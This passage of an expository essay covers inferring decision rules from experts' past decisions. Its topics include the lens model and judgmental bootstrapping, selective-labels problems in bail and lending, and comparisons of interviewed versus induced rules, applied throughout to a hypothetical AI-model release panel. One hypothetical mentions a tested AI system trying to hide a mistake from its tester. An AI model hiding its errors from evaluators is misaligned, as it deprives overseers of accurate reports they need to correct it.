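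An analyst could adapt this to the release panel by pairing each held system with a released one and asking the model what might explain the difference. Nobody would have to choose the factors in advance. The comparisons could reveal, for example, that the panel tends to hold a system when the test team has asked for more time, a factor that a form is unlikely to list. Panel members could also read the resulting rules and object to them.

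A language model also has an inductive bias, which is harder to inspect than the order of columns in a table. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what safety panels ought to care about. Given the ten reviews, it might choose outside testing over limited access because independent audits sound like the better reason. The onlookers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies similarly guessed people's reasons from what seemed plausible. Checking rules against the record removes those that fit badly, but can't distinguish between two that fit equally well.

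Rules stated in words can also be too vague to test. The rule "Hold systems whose safeguards are inadequate" may score very well because the model applying it can use any standard of adequacy. Researchers can check for this by giving the rules to several people or models who have not seen the panel's decisions. If they reach different verdicts on the same file, the rule leaves most of the judgement to whoever applies it.

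### Formulas that imitate a judge

Sometimes an expert weighs several factors against each other rather than applying sharp conditions. A formula can imitate this by adding up points. In the ten reviews, an analyst might give a system four points for failing the danger test, two for having no outside testing and one for open access. The three held systems score seven, and no released system scores more than four. Any threshold from five to seven therefore reproduces every decision, but the choice of threshold determines whether a system that failed the danger test and has only one safeguard would be held.

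With a larger record, analysts usually find the weights by linear regression, which chooses the weights that bring the formula's scores as close as possible to the expert's ratings. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) is named after this technique, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics. The method needs only the expert's judgements and the information she had, so it works even if nobody learns the right answers. The formula is often slightly better than the expert it copies, and an equation from the 1960s shows why.

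The equation belongs to the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge something they cannot observe directly from clues that they can:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Every symbol is a correlation, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r | How closely the expert's judgements follow the truth |
| Re | How closely the best weighted sum of the features follows the truth |
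| Rs | How closely a weighted sum fitted to the expert follows her judgements |
| G | How closely those two weighted sums agree with each other |
| C | How closely the parts that the two sums fail to explain agree with each other |

The first half of the equation describes an expert who adds up evidence. She does well if the features predict the truth, if she weighs them roughly as she should, and if she applies her weights consistently. The second half covers anything she gets right in some other way, such as when a doctor notices that a patient looks grey but the form has no box for colour.

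Suppose Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and G is 0.9. If C is 0, the expert's judgements have a correlation with the truth of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. A formula fitted to her judgements is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and the second half of the equation becomes 0. The formula's correlation with the truth is therefore G × Re, or 0.72, which makes it considerably more accurate than the expert, even though it was derived entirely from her judgements.

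The improvement comes from removing inconsistency. If the expert rates the same file six out of ten for danger on Monday and eight on Friday, the difference doesn't come from the system. The regression averages out such swings and keeps the weight the expert typically gives each factor. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) attributed this variation to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, and argued that it can only lower accuracy.

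The formula also discards any of the expert's knowledge that a weighted sum of the features cannot express. If C is 0.2 in the same example, the second half of the equation adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.09, which raises her correlation to 0.59. The formula's correlation is still 0.72, and she would need a C of just over 0.5 to match it. An expert whose judgements follow a weighted sum much more closely, with an Rs of 0.95, would need a C of only 0.19, because the formula gains little by removing her inconsistency.

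Researchers often call Rs "consistency", which is misleading because it measures how closely the formula matches the expert's judgments, usually on the same cases used to fit it. An expert can be perfectly consistent and still have a low Rs. The panel member in the earlier interview would worry about a system that refused only half of all dangerous requests, feel happier about one that refused nine in ten, and be suspicious of one that refused every request on the standard test. A weighted sum has to treat a higher refusal rate as always better or always worse, so it would miss her suspicion. Asking her to judge some files twice would show whether she was inconsistent or the formula was too simple.

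The formula also works only if the expert is right to some degree. If G is negative, meaning she tends to weigh the evidence the wrong way, the formula will be wrong more consistently than she is. Armstrong describes an example from 1917 in which a model of corn judges matched their ratings closely but hardly predicted the yield.

### How often the formula wins

Goldberg tested the idea on psychiatric diagnosis. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the records of 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics and asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. They saw only the patient's scores on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire. Many psychologists thought this diagnosis depended on subtle patterns among the scores. If so, a simple sum of the scores should have done badly.

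Goldberg fitted a formula to the ratings of each of 29 psychologists, then compared the formulas' predictions and the psychologists' ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86 per cent).

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
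| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Formula fitted to one psychologist (typical) | 0.31 |
| One psychologist (typical) | 0.28 |

The figures fit the lens model well. The average G was 0.68 and the average Re was 0.46, and their product is 0.31. The psychologists had an average Rs of 0.77 and an average C of only 0.08, so whatever patterns they saw beyond the weighted sum did not make up for their inconsistency. But the typical gain was only 0.03. "Diagnosis" here also means the hospital's opinion, which could be wrong.

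A formula needs enough cases to find the weights. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients, about 86, and tested it on the rest, it beat the psychologist in 72 per cent of comparisons. At the site where the psychologists had been most accurate, he also tried smaller samples, and formulas built from 33 cases beat them in 62 per cent. The release panel's hundred files are therefore a usable but modest sample. Each file also contains less information than one of Goldberg's cases, because his psychologists placed each patient on an eleven-step scale and the panel recorded only "release" or "hold".

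Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. Averaging cancels much of each person's inconsistency, so a formula had little left to remove, and fitting one to the average gave slightly worse results than the average itself. A release panel also pools opinions to some extent, so a formula would probably help a panel less than it would help a lone reviewer. However, panel members talk before they decide, so they may share errors that 29 separate raters would not.

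The top line of the table shows that learning from outcomes beats learning from experts when outcomes are available. Goldberg recommended his method only for cases without known outcomes, but he could only test it on cases that had them, and he assumed that the result would carry over. That seems reasonable if experts have gained some real knowledge from occasional feedback. If they have had almost no feedback, nobody can check whether G is even positive. Goldberg also found no dependable way to identify the best psychologist without knowing the diagnoses. The psychologists whose ratings followed a formula most closely were no more accurate than the others.

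The lens model equation implies that the formula beats the expert whenever G·Re·(1 − Rs) is larger than C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²), in other words when the formula gains more accuracy from consistency than it loses by leaving out some of the expert's knowledge. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combines this kind of reasoning with data from many studies and concludes that the formula will be slightly better under almost any realistic conditions. Camerer thought people could therefore use it with confidence even when they had no outcomes to check it against.

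Later reviews support the general finding, but they offer weaker support for replacing experienced experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, people's judgements correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average, and the formulas fitted to those people's judgements at 0.64. The other terms averaged 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C.

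Karelaia and Hogarth calculated 0.64 from G and Re without testing the formulas on new cases, and they note that only such a test would be conclusive. Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises in which students learned an artificial rule. When a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth often assumed it was 0, which is reasonable for artificial tasks but lowers the average.

C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the features themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that people who found or assessed the features themselves were using information that the researchers had left out of the formula, which is how tacit knowledge would appear in the equation. The formula's advantage was smaller for experts and for people who assessed the features themselves, and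 the members of a release panel reading a long file are both.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, since people at work seldom get either. That left 35 studies of 52 tasks. The formula was more accurate in 42 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07, though individual tasks varied widely. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10).

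| Task | Judges | Formula's gain over the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, from patient profiles | 9 nuclear medicine physicians | +0.07 |
| A magazine's advertising sales | 13 managers and sales staff | +0.07 |
| Bankruptcy of large companies | 43 bank loan officers | +0.03 |
| Next day's temperature and rainfall | 2 expert forecasters and 2 students | 0.00 |
| Survival with Hodgkin's disease, from biopsy slides | 3 pathologists | −0.01 |
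| Success of life insurance salesmen | 16 agency managers | −0.08 |
| IQ, from the results of an inkblot test | 10 clinical experts | −0.14 and −0.17 |

Kaufmann and Wittmann believe that figures like these understate the formula's value. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies, the average gain rose to 0.23. The correction estimates how people and formulas would compare with perfect measurements, which no panel will have. Without it, experts and the formulas fitted to them perform about equally well. A formula that only matches the experts still has some practical value for a company whose experts are leaving, because the company can keep using it after they go.

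### Who chooses the features

A finding by Robyn Dawes casts doubt on how much of an expert's judgment these formulas capture. The full title of Dawes (1972), *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, includes the phrase "the superiority of random linear models to real judges". If formulas with random weights can beat experts, then a formula fitted to an expert's decisions may owe little of its success to the weights it learned from her. But someone still has to choose the features and make sure that each one points in the right direction, for example so that a higher number always means more danger, and most of the expertise may lie in those choices.

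This strengthens Bloomfield's objection that rule induction depends on a list of features, which usually comes from asking the expert. He thought the features were perhaps the most important input to an induction program, and noted that Expert-Ease, the program he studied, could not help choose them. Bratko and Michie replied that interviewers need the right features just as much. They added that induction can help an expert correct her list, by showing where a feature is missing or by never using one she had thought important.

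Their reply is fair, but as they acknowledged, it depends on having plenty of cases. Listing every feature anyone can think of and letting the program discard the useless ones is dangerous when the record is small. In the ten-review example, the second question in the tree had to sort only five systems, two releases and three holds. A feature no better than a coin toss would separate them perfectly one time in sixteen. With twenty such features, the chance that at least one would do so is 72 per cent. The tree might then use an irrelevant feature, such as whether the review took place on a Tuesday. An expert would spot that one, but as Bloomfield warned, she may not spot a spurious feature that sounds sensible.

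Choosing features also means deciding how to express them. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease a list of points and asked it to learn which lay on the line where X equals Y. The program had only the separate values of X and Y, so it divided the area into boxes and labelled each one "yes" or "no". Bratko and Michie answered that a rule can be no better than the language available for writing it. The program would have found the rule at once if it had also been given whether X equals Y as a feature.

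The release panel would have the same problem with the rule from the earlier interview, which depends on the gap between two refusal rates. A decision tree can test only one column at a time, so if the files list the two rates separately, it would need many tests to approximate the rule, and a hundred files might not be enough to support them. With a column for the gap, the tree would need only one test. But the analyst would first have to know that the gap was worth calculating, and in that example it took an interview to find out.

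Even a good feature may be hard to record consistently. "Limited access" could mean fifty trusted researchers or fifty thousand paying customers. Bloomfield pointed out that an expert may be sure that a factor matters but unsure how to define its values, and that different users may classify an odd case differently. He wanted experts to agree in advance on how to treat such cases. He also wanted them to have deeper reasons for believing a rule than that it looked plausible, and to learn those reasons the analyst has to ask the experts.

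## What a record of decisions leaves out

An analyst who learns rules from the panel's hundred files has only what someone recorded in them. Some systems never had a file, and the existing files may omit much of what the panel knew and why it decided as it did. They also cannot contain what the systems the panel held back would have done.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose that three of the panel's sixty released systems caused harm, which is 5 per cent of releases. To know what share of all its systems would cause harm, the company would also have to know about the forty that the panel held. Releasing all one hundred would have caused harm in 3 cases if the forty were all harmless and in 43 if they were all harmful, so the record is compatible with any rate from 3 to 43 per cent.

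The bottom of that range is not very plausible, since the panel would have had to hold forty harmless systems while letting three harmful ones through. If the panel chose no better than chance, the held systems were about as dangerous as the released ones and the overall figure is about 5 per cent. If it chose better than chance, the figure is higher, but how much higher depends on the panel's skill, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

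The same gap makes it harder to test an induced rule against the panel. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning in its small-loans business. If the program would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. He had no repayment record to check for loans the program would have approved but the officer refused, because those loans were never made.

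Suppose an induced rule would hold six of the panel's sixty releases, including two of the three harmful ones, and would release ten of the panel's forty holds. Suppose also that a needless hold is a tenth as bad as a harmful release. The six extra holds are a known gain of 1.6 harms prevented, because they prevent two harms and add four needless holds. The effect of the ten extra releases could range from preventing the equivalent of one more harm, if all are harmless, to adding ten harms, if all are harmful. The rule is therefore somewhere between 2.6 harms better than the panel and 8.4 harms worse.

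D'Amour's formula for the width of this range is (1 + c) times the share of all cases that the humans refused and the program would approve, where c is how bad a needless refusal is relative to a harmful approval. Here that is 1.1 × 0.10, or 11 harms per hundred reviews. The range would be just as wide with a thousand files in the same proportions.

### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and proposed a way around part of it. Its main example was bail. American judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, and only released defendants can miss a court date. But some judges release more people than others, so lenient judges' records include outcomes that strict judges' records lack.

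Suppose two judges each see a hundred defendants, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss theirs. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and we count the ten riskiest as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, the algorithm has released 80 people, of whom 13 missed court, compared with the strict judge's 16. This method, called contraction, uses only observed outcomes. It can test only rules that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge, so it can't show whether the ten people that both the lenient judge and the algorithm would jail would have come to court.

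The same five researchers took the idea further in a working paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). They had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a program to predict from each defendant's criminal record and current charge whether they would fail to appear in court. The program predicted that 62.6 per cent of the riskiest hundredth of defendants would fail to appear. Judges released nearly half of that group, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

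The judges might have known the risk and accepted it. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges of different strictness who had received similar cases more or less by chance. If strict judges ranked defendants as the program did but jailed people at a lower level of risk, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those the lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have chosen all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

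| Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges | Increase in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Same fall, jailing the riskiest first | 6.3 percentage points | 18.7% |
| Same increase in jailing, riskiest first | 13.0 percentage points | 32.9% |

The paper's best-known estimates are that if the program made every decision, there could be about 25 per cent fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 42 per cent fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. Unlike the figures in the table, these estimates rely on the assumption that defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues needed it because the program would release some people whom judges jailed. They call the assumption strong, but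 they got broadly similar results when they assumed that the jailed defendants were much riskier than their records suggested.

A release panel has no more lenient counterpart to compare it with. The panel may have been more lenient in some years than in others, but the systems it reviewed changed too. A company could create the comparison by sending each new system at random to one of two panels. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), who studied randomized trials in which some human decision-makers get a program's advice and others do not. Chance gives both groups about the same number of harmful cases, so if one group releases two fewer of them, it must have held two more. The trial can therefore compare the two groups without anyone seeing what would have happened in the held cases. It still gives only a range for how a program would perform alone, though a narrower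 range than a comparison with the most lenient group would give. When harm is rare, a hundred reviews would be far too few for such a trial.

Interviews can't fill this gap, but the company could perhaps observe some of the missing outcomes by running withheld systems in a closed setting with few users, as long as the danger would show up there.

### What the panel knew but nobody wrote down

Suppose ten systems have identical entries in their files. The panel released eight, none of which caused harm, and held two. An analyst who fills in missing outcomes from similar cases will assume those two would have been harmless too. But a tester may have told the panel that both had tried to hide a mistake from her. The analyst's method would then make a more lenient rule look safe, because the panel had held the dangerous systems for a reason the files do not contain.

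*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes the same point about judges, who probably rely on private information when they release people. To get a single figure despite the missing outcomes, statisticians usually assume that cases with the same recorded features got through at random, and that every kind of case had some chance of getting through. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on these two assumptions for its exact results, and offers only a range for judges who see more than the record. Both assumptions look doubtful for the panel, which hears things that are not in the file and would never release certain kinds of system.

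Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges' private information improved their decisions. They trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions rather than what defendants went on to do, then used it to rank defendants for release, starting with those a judge would be most likely to release. This is Goldberg's method of modelling the expert, on a far larger scale. The program used only the file, so judges should have done better than it if they were making good use of things they saw in court, but the program did much better. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded influences, which might include a judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, were mostly noise.

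That result is a reason not to assume that whatever an expert leaves out of the file must be wisdom. But the program learned from many judges, so part of its advantage was that of an average over an individual. The result also reflects the net effect of good and bad influences, and some judges may have noticed useful things that other judges' noise outweighed. A panel that spends days questioning a test team probably learns more that isn't in the file than a judge does from looking at a defendant.

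The company can run a smaller test by giving a panel member only the recorded features of twenty old cases, then giving her the complete files some weeks later. If she matches the original decisions on eighteen cases with the complete files but only eleven with the features alone, the recorded features leave out something that matters. If she still disagrees with an original decision after seeing the complete file, she was either inconsistent or relying on something that nobody recorded. An interviewer can ask what else she knew about those systems, and this is one of the gaps that interviews fill best.

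### Reasons written after the decision

Many files give a reason for the decision, and a language model that reads them will probably use it. Some reasons are too general to help, such as "insufficient assurance", which would fit all forty holds. Others are specific but were chosen after the decision, by someone who knew that lawyers or a regulator might read the minutes and picked the reason that was easiest to defend. The shoppers in the stocking experiment believed the wrong reasons they gave for their choices, but a person drafting minutes may know that the real argument was about something else.

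An analyst can check a stated reason against the other files. Suppose the panel gave "no outside testing" as its reason for holding twelve systems, but released twenty others that had no outside testing either. The lack of testing may have mattered, but it was not enough on its own, and something else separated the two groups. Messages and drafts from before the vote can also show whether anyone raised the issue.

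Sometimes facts about the decision-maker predict a decision that the written reasons attribute entirely to the case. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes research by Ash and Chen on 26 appeal judges who later joined the US Supreme Court. Ash and Chen scored each judge's earlier opinions by how closely the phrases resembled those of Democratic or Republican judges. Judges with the most Republican phrasing were 23 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote on the Supreme Court than those with the most Democratic phrasing. The judges' legal reasons may have been sincere, since a conservative judge may find conservative arguments more convincing. But someone who learned rules only from the stated reasons would miss a good predictor of the votes.

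Interviews can recover some of the real reasons, mainly for recent cases. The interviewer should question the panel member before she rereads the minutes, because afterwards she may just repeat them. Even if she hasn't reread them, she may have good cause to repeat the official reason if it protected her or the company.

### Pressure, liability and cost

A panel can also be frank about its reasons and still decide on grounds that have little to do with danger. People will see the mistake if it releases a system that causes harm, but not if it holds back one that would have been harmless. A member who worries about blame or a lawsuit therefore has a reason to hold systems back, while a launch date or a rival's announcement adds pressure to release them. Rules inferred from the record will reflect both kinds of pressure, but they will look like judgements about safety.

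Even with a great many cases, it is hard to tell misjudgments of risk from differences in values. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) set out to find whether New York judges misjudge the risk that defendants will fail to appear or have their own views about which cases deserve bail. It notes that one of the main obstacles is that nobody knows what those views are. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have overestimated the risk, or may have estimated it correctly and been unwilling to accept it.

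*Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a Courthouse News article, reports that Rambachan, an economist at MIT, tried to answer this using the same 758,027 New York cases. He found that the decisions of at least 32 per cent of judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility, which means weighing how likely each result is against how much one minds it. Roughly speaking, these judges' preferences could not explain their decisions, so some of them were probably misjudging the risks. The other judges may also have misjudged the risks, but the study could not rule out preferences as the explanation for their decisions.

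The panel could avoid much of this difficulty by separately recording how likely it thinks serious harm is and how much risk it will accept. For old cases, the analyst can add columns for the pressures and check whether the decisions vary with them. Suppose 28 systems had similar test results. The panel held eight of the sixteen it reviewed in ordinary weeks, but only one of the twelve reviewed in the fortnight before an announced launch. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in forty. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as engineers fixing more problems before a launch, but it would be worth asking the panel about.

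Money can affect a record in a less obvious way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bail judge often sets a sum of money, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. A program that learns from who stayed in jail will partly learn who was poor. The company's archive would have a similar fault if "not released" included systems that the panel approved and the finance department then dropped. The analyst needs the panel's vote, which may differ from what happened to the system.

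Inconsistent decisions can be useful, even though they make an expert less accurate. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studies how employers screen job applications and argues that a program can correct the biases in past decisions only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. If an employer always rejects a certain kind of applicant, the program has no results from which to learn that the policy was wrong, but a few erratic acceptances would provide some. Similarly, a panel that occasionally released systems it would normally hold back would leave a more informative record, though few companies would want to collect safety data that way.

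### Agreement as a filter

If reviewers give way to different moods and pressures, comparing their decisions may show which are worth copying. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) first proposed this comparison to handle missing outcomes, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The standard corrections are unsuitable for cases that are never approved, such as offenders who are not eligible for bail. When experts consistently refused a type of case, the researchers treated the missing outcomes as bad.

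*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), the most recent version, addresses the broader problem that recorded outcomes often capture only part of what experts care about. A log of harms in the first six months after release, for example, would miss any harm that took a year to appear. The program therefore learns from the experts' decisions in cases where the experts agree, and from recorded outcomes in other cases.

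Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement indirectly, using influence functions, which measure how much a model's prediction would change if some of its training cases counted for more or less. A predicted refusal that draws on many reviewers' past decisions is more likely to be a shared judgement than one that depends mainly on a single reviewer's, which may only reflect her habit. In simulations of a clinical setting and in real data from child welfare services, combining outcomes with expert decisions in this way predicted better than learning from either alone.

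Using the panel's agreement to fill in missing outcomes works less well when harm is rare. Suppose the members voted privately and were unanimous on 25 of the 40 held systems. Counting those 25 as harmful would raise the lowest possible harm rate from 3 to 28 per cent. But a sensible panel would unanimously hold a system with a one in ten chance of serious harm, and nine in ten such systems would turn out to be harmless. It is therefore safer to imitate the panel's decision to hold a system than to record that system as harmful.

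Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. If every lift inspector in a city learned from the same teacher to close old lifts and ignore the brakes, the filter would treat their worst decisions as the most trustworthy. Members of one company's panel read the same test reports and answer to the same executives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work independently.

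### Systems that never had a file

Comparing reviewers doesn't help with a system that none of them reviewed. Suppose an engineer mentions a new system to a panel member, who tells him it would never pass, so the engineer drops it. That is a safety decision, perhaps an important one, but the archive has no record of it.

Because of such vetoes, an induction program can miss the panel's firmest rules. Suppose everyone at the company knows that the panel will not accept a system that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, so nobody submits one. Every file then records "no" for that feature. A feature that never varies has an information gain of zero, so ID3 will never test it, and it cannot help AQ tell holds from releases either. If such a system were ever submitted, the induced rules would ignore the most important fact about it.

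Near misses are lost from the record in a different way. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous fault two days after a release and fixes it before anybody exploits it. The archive will list that release among the 57 that caused no harm, though it is better evidence of the panel's judgement than most of the others. To find such cases, the analyst can look for urgent fixes and withdrawn versions in the weeks after each release. The analyst can also compare the list of systems the company built with the list the panel reviewed. If the company built 130 systems and the panel saw 100, somebody should find out what happened to the other 30.

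A panel's record of decisions leaves out systems that their own engineers decided not to submit. Some of these will have been too expensive or not very good. For the rest, an interview may be the only source of information, but the panel members may be the wrong people to ask because they may never have heard of these systems.

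## Experiments that compared the two methods

The company could try both methods on its own panel by writing down the rules that members state in interviews, working out a second set from the hundred files, and seeing which set does better on the next twenty systems. Researchers have run experiments like this on other tasks, but Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, call such comparisons "very rare". They suggest this is because few organisations will pay to build two systems for one job, developers keep good commercial systems secret, and people seldom publish their failures.

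The best-known experiment compared the two methods on diagnosing soybean diseases. A team at the University of Illinois was building PLANT/ds, a program to help growers identify these diseases, and gave it two sets of rules. For the first set, the team turned plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis into formal rules. Michalski's induction program derived the second set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. Michalski and Chilausky reported in 1980 that the induced rules did better. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) summarised the results on 340 cases.

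The induced rules ranked the right disease first for 97.6 per cent of the plants (8 failures), and the pathologists' stated rules did so for 71.8 per cent (96 failures). PLANT/ds could also list alternatives when several diseases scored almost equally well. With those included, the lists contained the right disease for 100 per cent of the plants under the induced rules and 96.9 per cent under the stated ones. The lists were of similar length, averaging 2.6 and 2.9 diseases. So the pathologists' rules nearly always put the right disease on a short list, but often didn't rank it first.

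### How much of the soybean gap came from the interviews

The scoring method may have caused some of those failures. PLANT/ds could not use the pathologists' rules as they had stated them, so the team scored each condition 1 if the plant met it and 0 if it did not. They averaged the scores for important conditions and confirming conditions separately, then weighted the two averages at 80 and 20 per cent to get each disease's total.

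A plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August meets all three important conditions in the rule for powdery mildew and one of the two confirming conditions, so the disease scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½, or 0.90. The rule for downy mildew has seven important conditions, one of which is mildew on the lower surface. The plant fails that one and meets the other six, so downy mildew scores 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × ½, or 0.79. PLANT/ds lists every disease that scores within 0.2 of the top score, so downy mildew stays on the list even though the mildew is on the upper surface.

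Failing one important condition lowers a disease's score by 0.27 if its rule has three such conditions, but by only 0.11 if it has seven. A pathologist who listed more symptoms therefore made each one count for less, presumably without meaning to. The team scored the induced rules in a similar way, but the induction program had built those rules by contrasting each disease with the others, while the pathologists had described the diseases one at a time.

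Michalski and colleagues tried several scoring methods and kept the best one for each set of rules. They also chose by experiment how high a disease had to score before the program would suggest it, settling on 0.65 for the stated rules and 0.80 for the induced ones. If they made these choices using the 340 test cases, both results look a little better than they should.

The team chose features that a grower could report without special training or tools such as a microscope, so the pathologists also had to express their knowledge in a grower's terms. An expert who normally uses a microscope would have had to translate her knowledge into what a farmer could see in the field, while the induction program made that translation automatically from the cases. However, Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the induction program started with background knowledge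 from specialists, so the experiment compared interviews alone with induction plus some interviewing.

Rules that scored well were not always sensible. The induced rule for purple seed stain had two alternative sets of conditions. Under the second, any plant with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size has the disease, whatever colour the seeds are. This may work well as long as no other disease in the records fits that description. But a pathologist would probably never give such a rule, and it would misdiagnose any new disease that damaged seeds without shrinking them or affecting the leaves.

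*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) describes how Marion Edwards tried to repeat the analysis with the public copy of the soybean data and found errors in it. The data listed 144 plants with stems that were both normal and "lodged" (bent over), and 39 with no stem cankers but a recorded canker colour. Somebody had apparently swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the lodging column. Correcting the errors made little difference, since the stated rules identified an average of 82.9 per cent of each disease before and 83.0 per cent afterwards. Edwards did not have the original file, so she could not check whether the original experiment contained the same errors. But when she worked through some of the stated rules by hand, she could not reproduce the published scores.

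Edwards also noticed two odd rules. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-average rainfall, but all ten test plants with the disease came from places with above-average rainfall. This looks like a slip, perhaps a "less than" that should have been a "more than", and testing the rule on a few old cases would have exposed it. An induction program can't make that kind of slip, because it checks every rule against the cases. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall and the induced rule normal or low rainfall, and the two versions of the data that Edwards had seen disagreed about which was right.

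The right answers in this test also came from pathologists, and Edwards's tables label them "expert diagnosis". The experiment therefore came closer to measuring fidelity to the experts than accuracy, and induced rules that copied the pathologists' mistakes would have scored well for doing so. The result still shows that the pathologists' stated rules, as the team wrote them down and scored them, matched pathologists' diagnoses poorly. The scoring method and the restricted vocabulary make it hard to say how much of the 26-point gap reflects knowledge that the pathologists could not put into words.

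### People who wrote rules for their own judgements

Ben-David and Mandel removed some of these complications by having the same person make the judgements and write the rules. They asked business students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to grade a hundred invented lecturers. Each lecturer had ratings from 0 to 4 for the importance of what they taught, their teaching method, their attitude to students and their ability to interest them. The business students gave each lecturer an overall grade on the same scale, then tried to write if–then rules that would reproduce their grades.

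Grading the lecturers took most students less than twenty minutes, but writing the rules took most of them over an hour, and many gave up. Only 14 of the 39 students who did the grading finished a set of rules that satisfied them.

For each of the 14, the researchers used 70 per cent of the grades to fit a regression formula and two learning programs, one of which was a neural network. They then compared all the predictions with the student's own grades for the remaining lecturers, about thirty per student. The yardstick was mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades. It was 1.27 for the students' rules, 0.53 for the regression formulas and 0.32 for the neural networks. In other words, the rules were typically off by a little more than one grade and the networks by about half a grade. (The printed averages are slightly lower than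 the average of the individual results in the paper, but the order of the methods is the same.)

The neural network beat the stated rules for every student. Regression beat them for 13 of the 14 students and failed badly for the other. Excluding that student, the regression formulas were almost as good as the networks, so most of these students were doing something close to adding up points.

On average, the students' descriptions of their own grading predicted their grades less accurately than using the average grade for every lecturer would have. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so using the average would have given a mean squared error of about 0.98.

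The rules were also less consistent than the grades. Ben-David and Mandel counted a contradiction whenever one lecturer was at least as good as another on all four ratings but got a lower grade. This happened in about 1.9 per cent of comparisons between the students' grades and 4.4 per cent of those between their rules. Olson (1995) notes in *The Role of Rules and Examples in the Process of Knowledge Acquisition* that a set of rules has to be complete and free of contradictions. Four ratings with five steps each can be combined in 625 ways, and the students wrote an average of 13 rules to cover them.

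The experiment tests fidelity cleanly but can't test accuracy, because an invented lecturer has no true grade. It also tested only first drafts of the students' rules. Unlike the physiologist behind PUFF, the students had no engineers to test their rules and show them the failures, and Ben-David and Mandel acknowledge that real expert systems go through many versions. They also acknowledge that their subjects were students, that the task was simple and perhaps needed no expertise, and that people may not try very hard when evaluating imaginary lecturers. A panel member who had spent ten years explaining her decisions to colleagues might write much better rules.

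### Stated weights and fitted weights

The comparison is simpler when the expert decides by adding up points, because an analyst can ask her for the weights directly. Suppose a panel member divides 100 points between three considerations according to how much each matters to her, giving 40 to the danger test, 30 to outside testing and 30 to limited access. The analyst then fits a formula to her past decisions, a method psychologists call policy capturing, and gets weights of 75, 20 and 5. The difference could mean that she has little idea how she decides.

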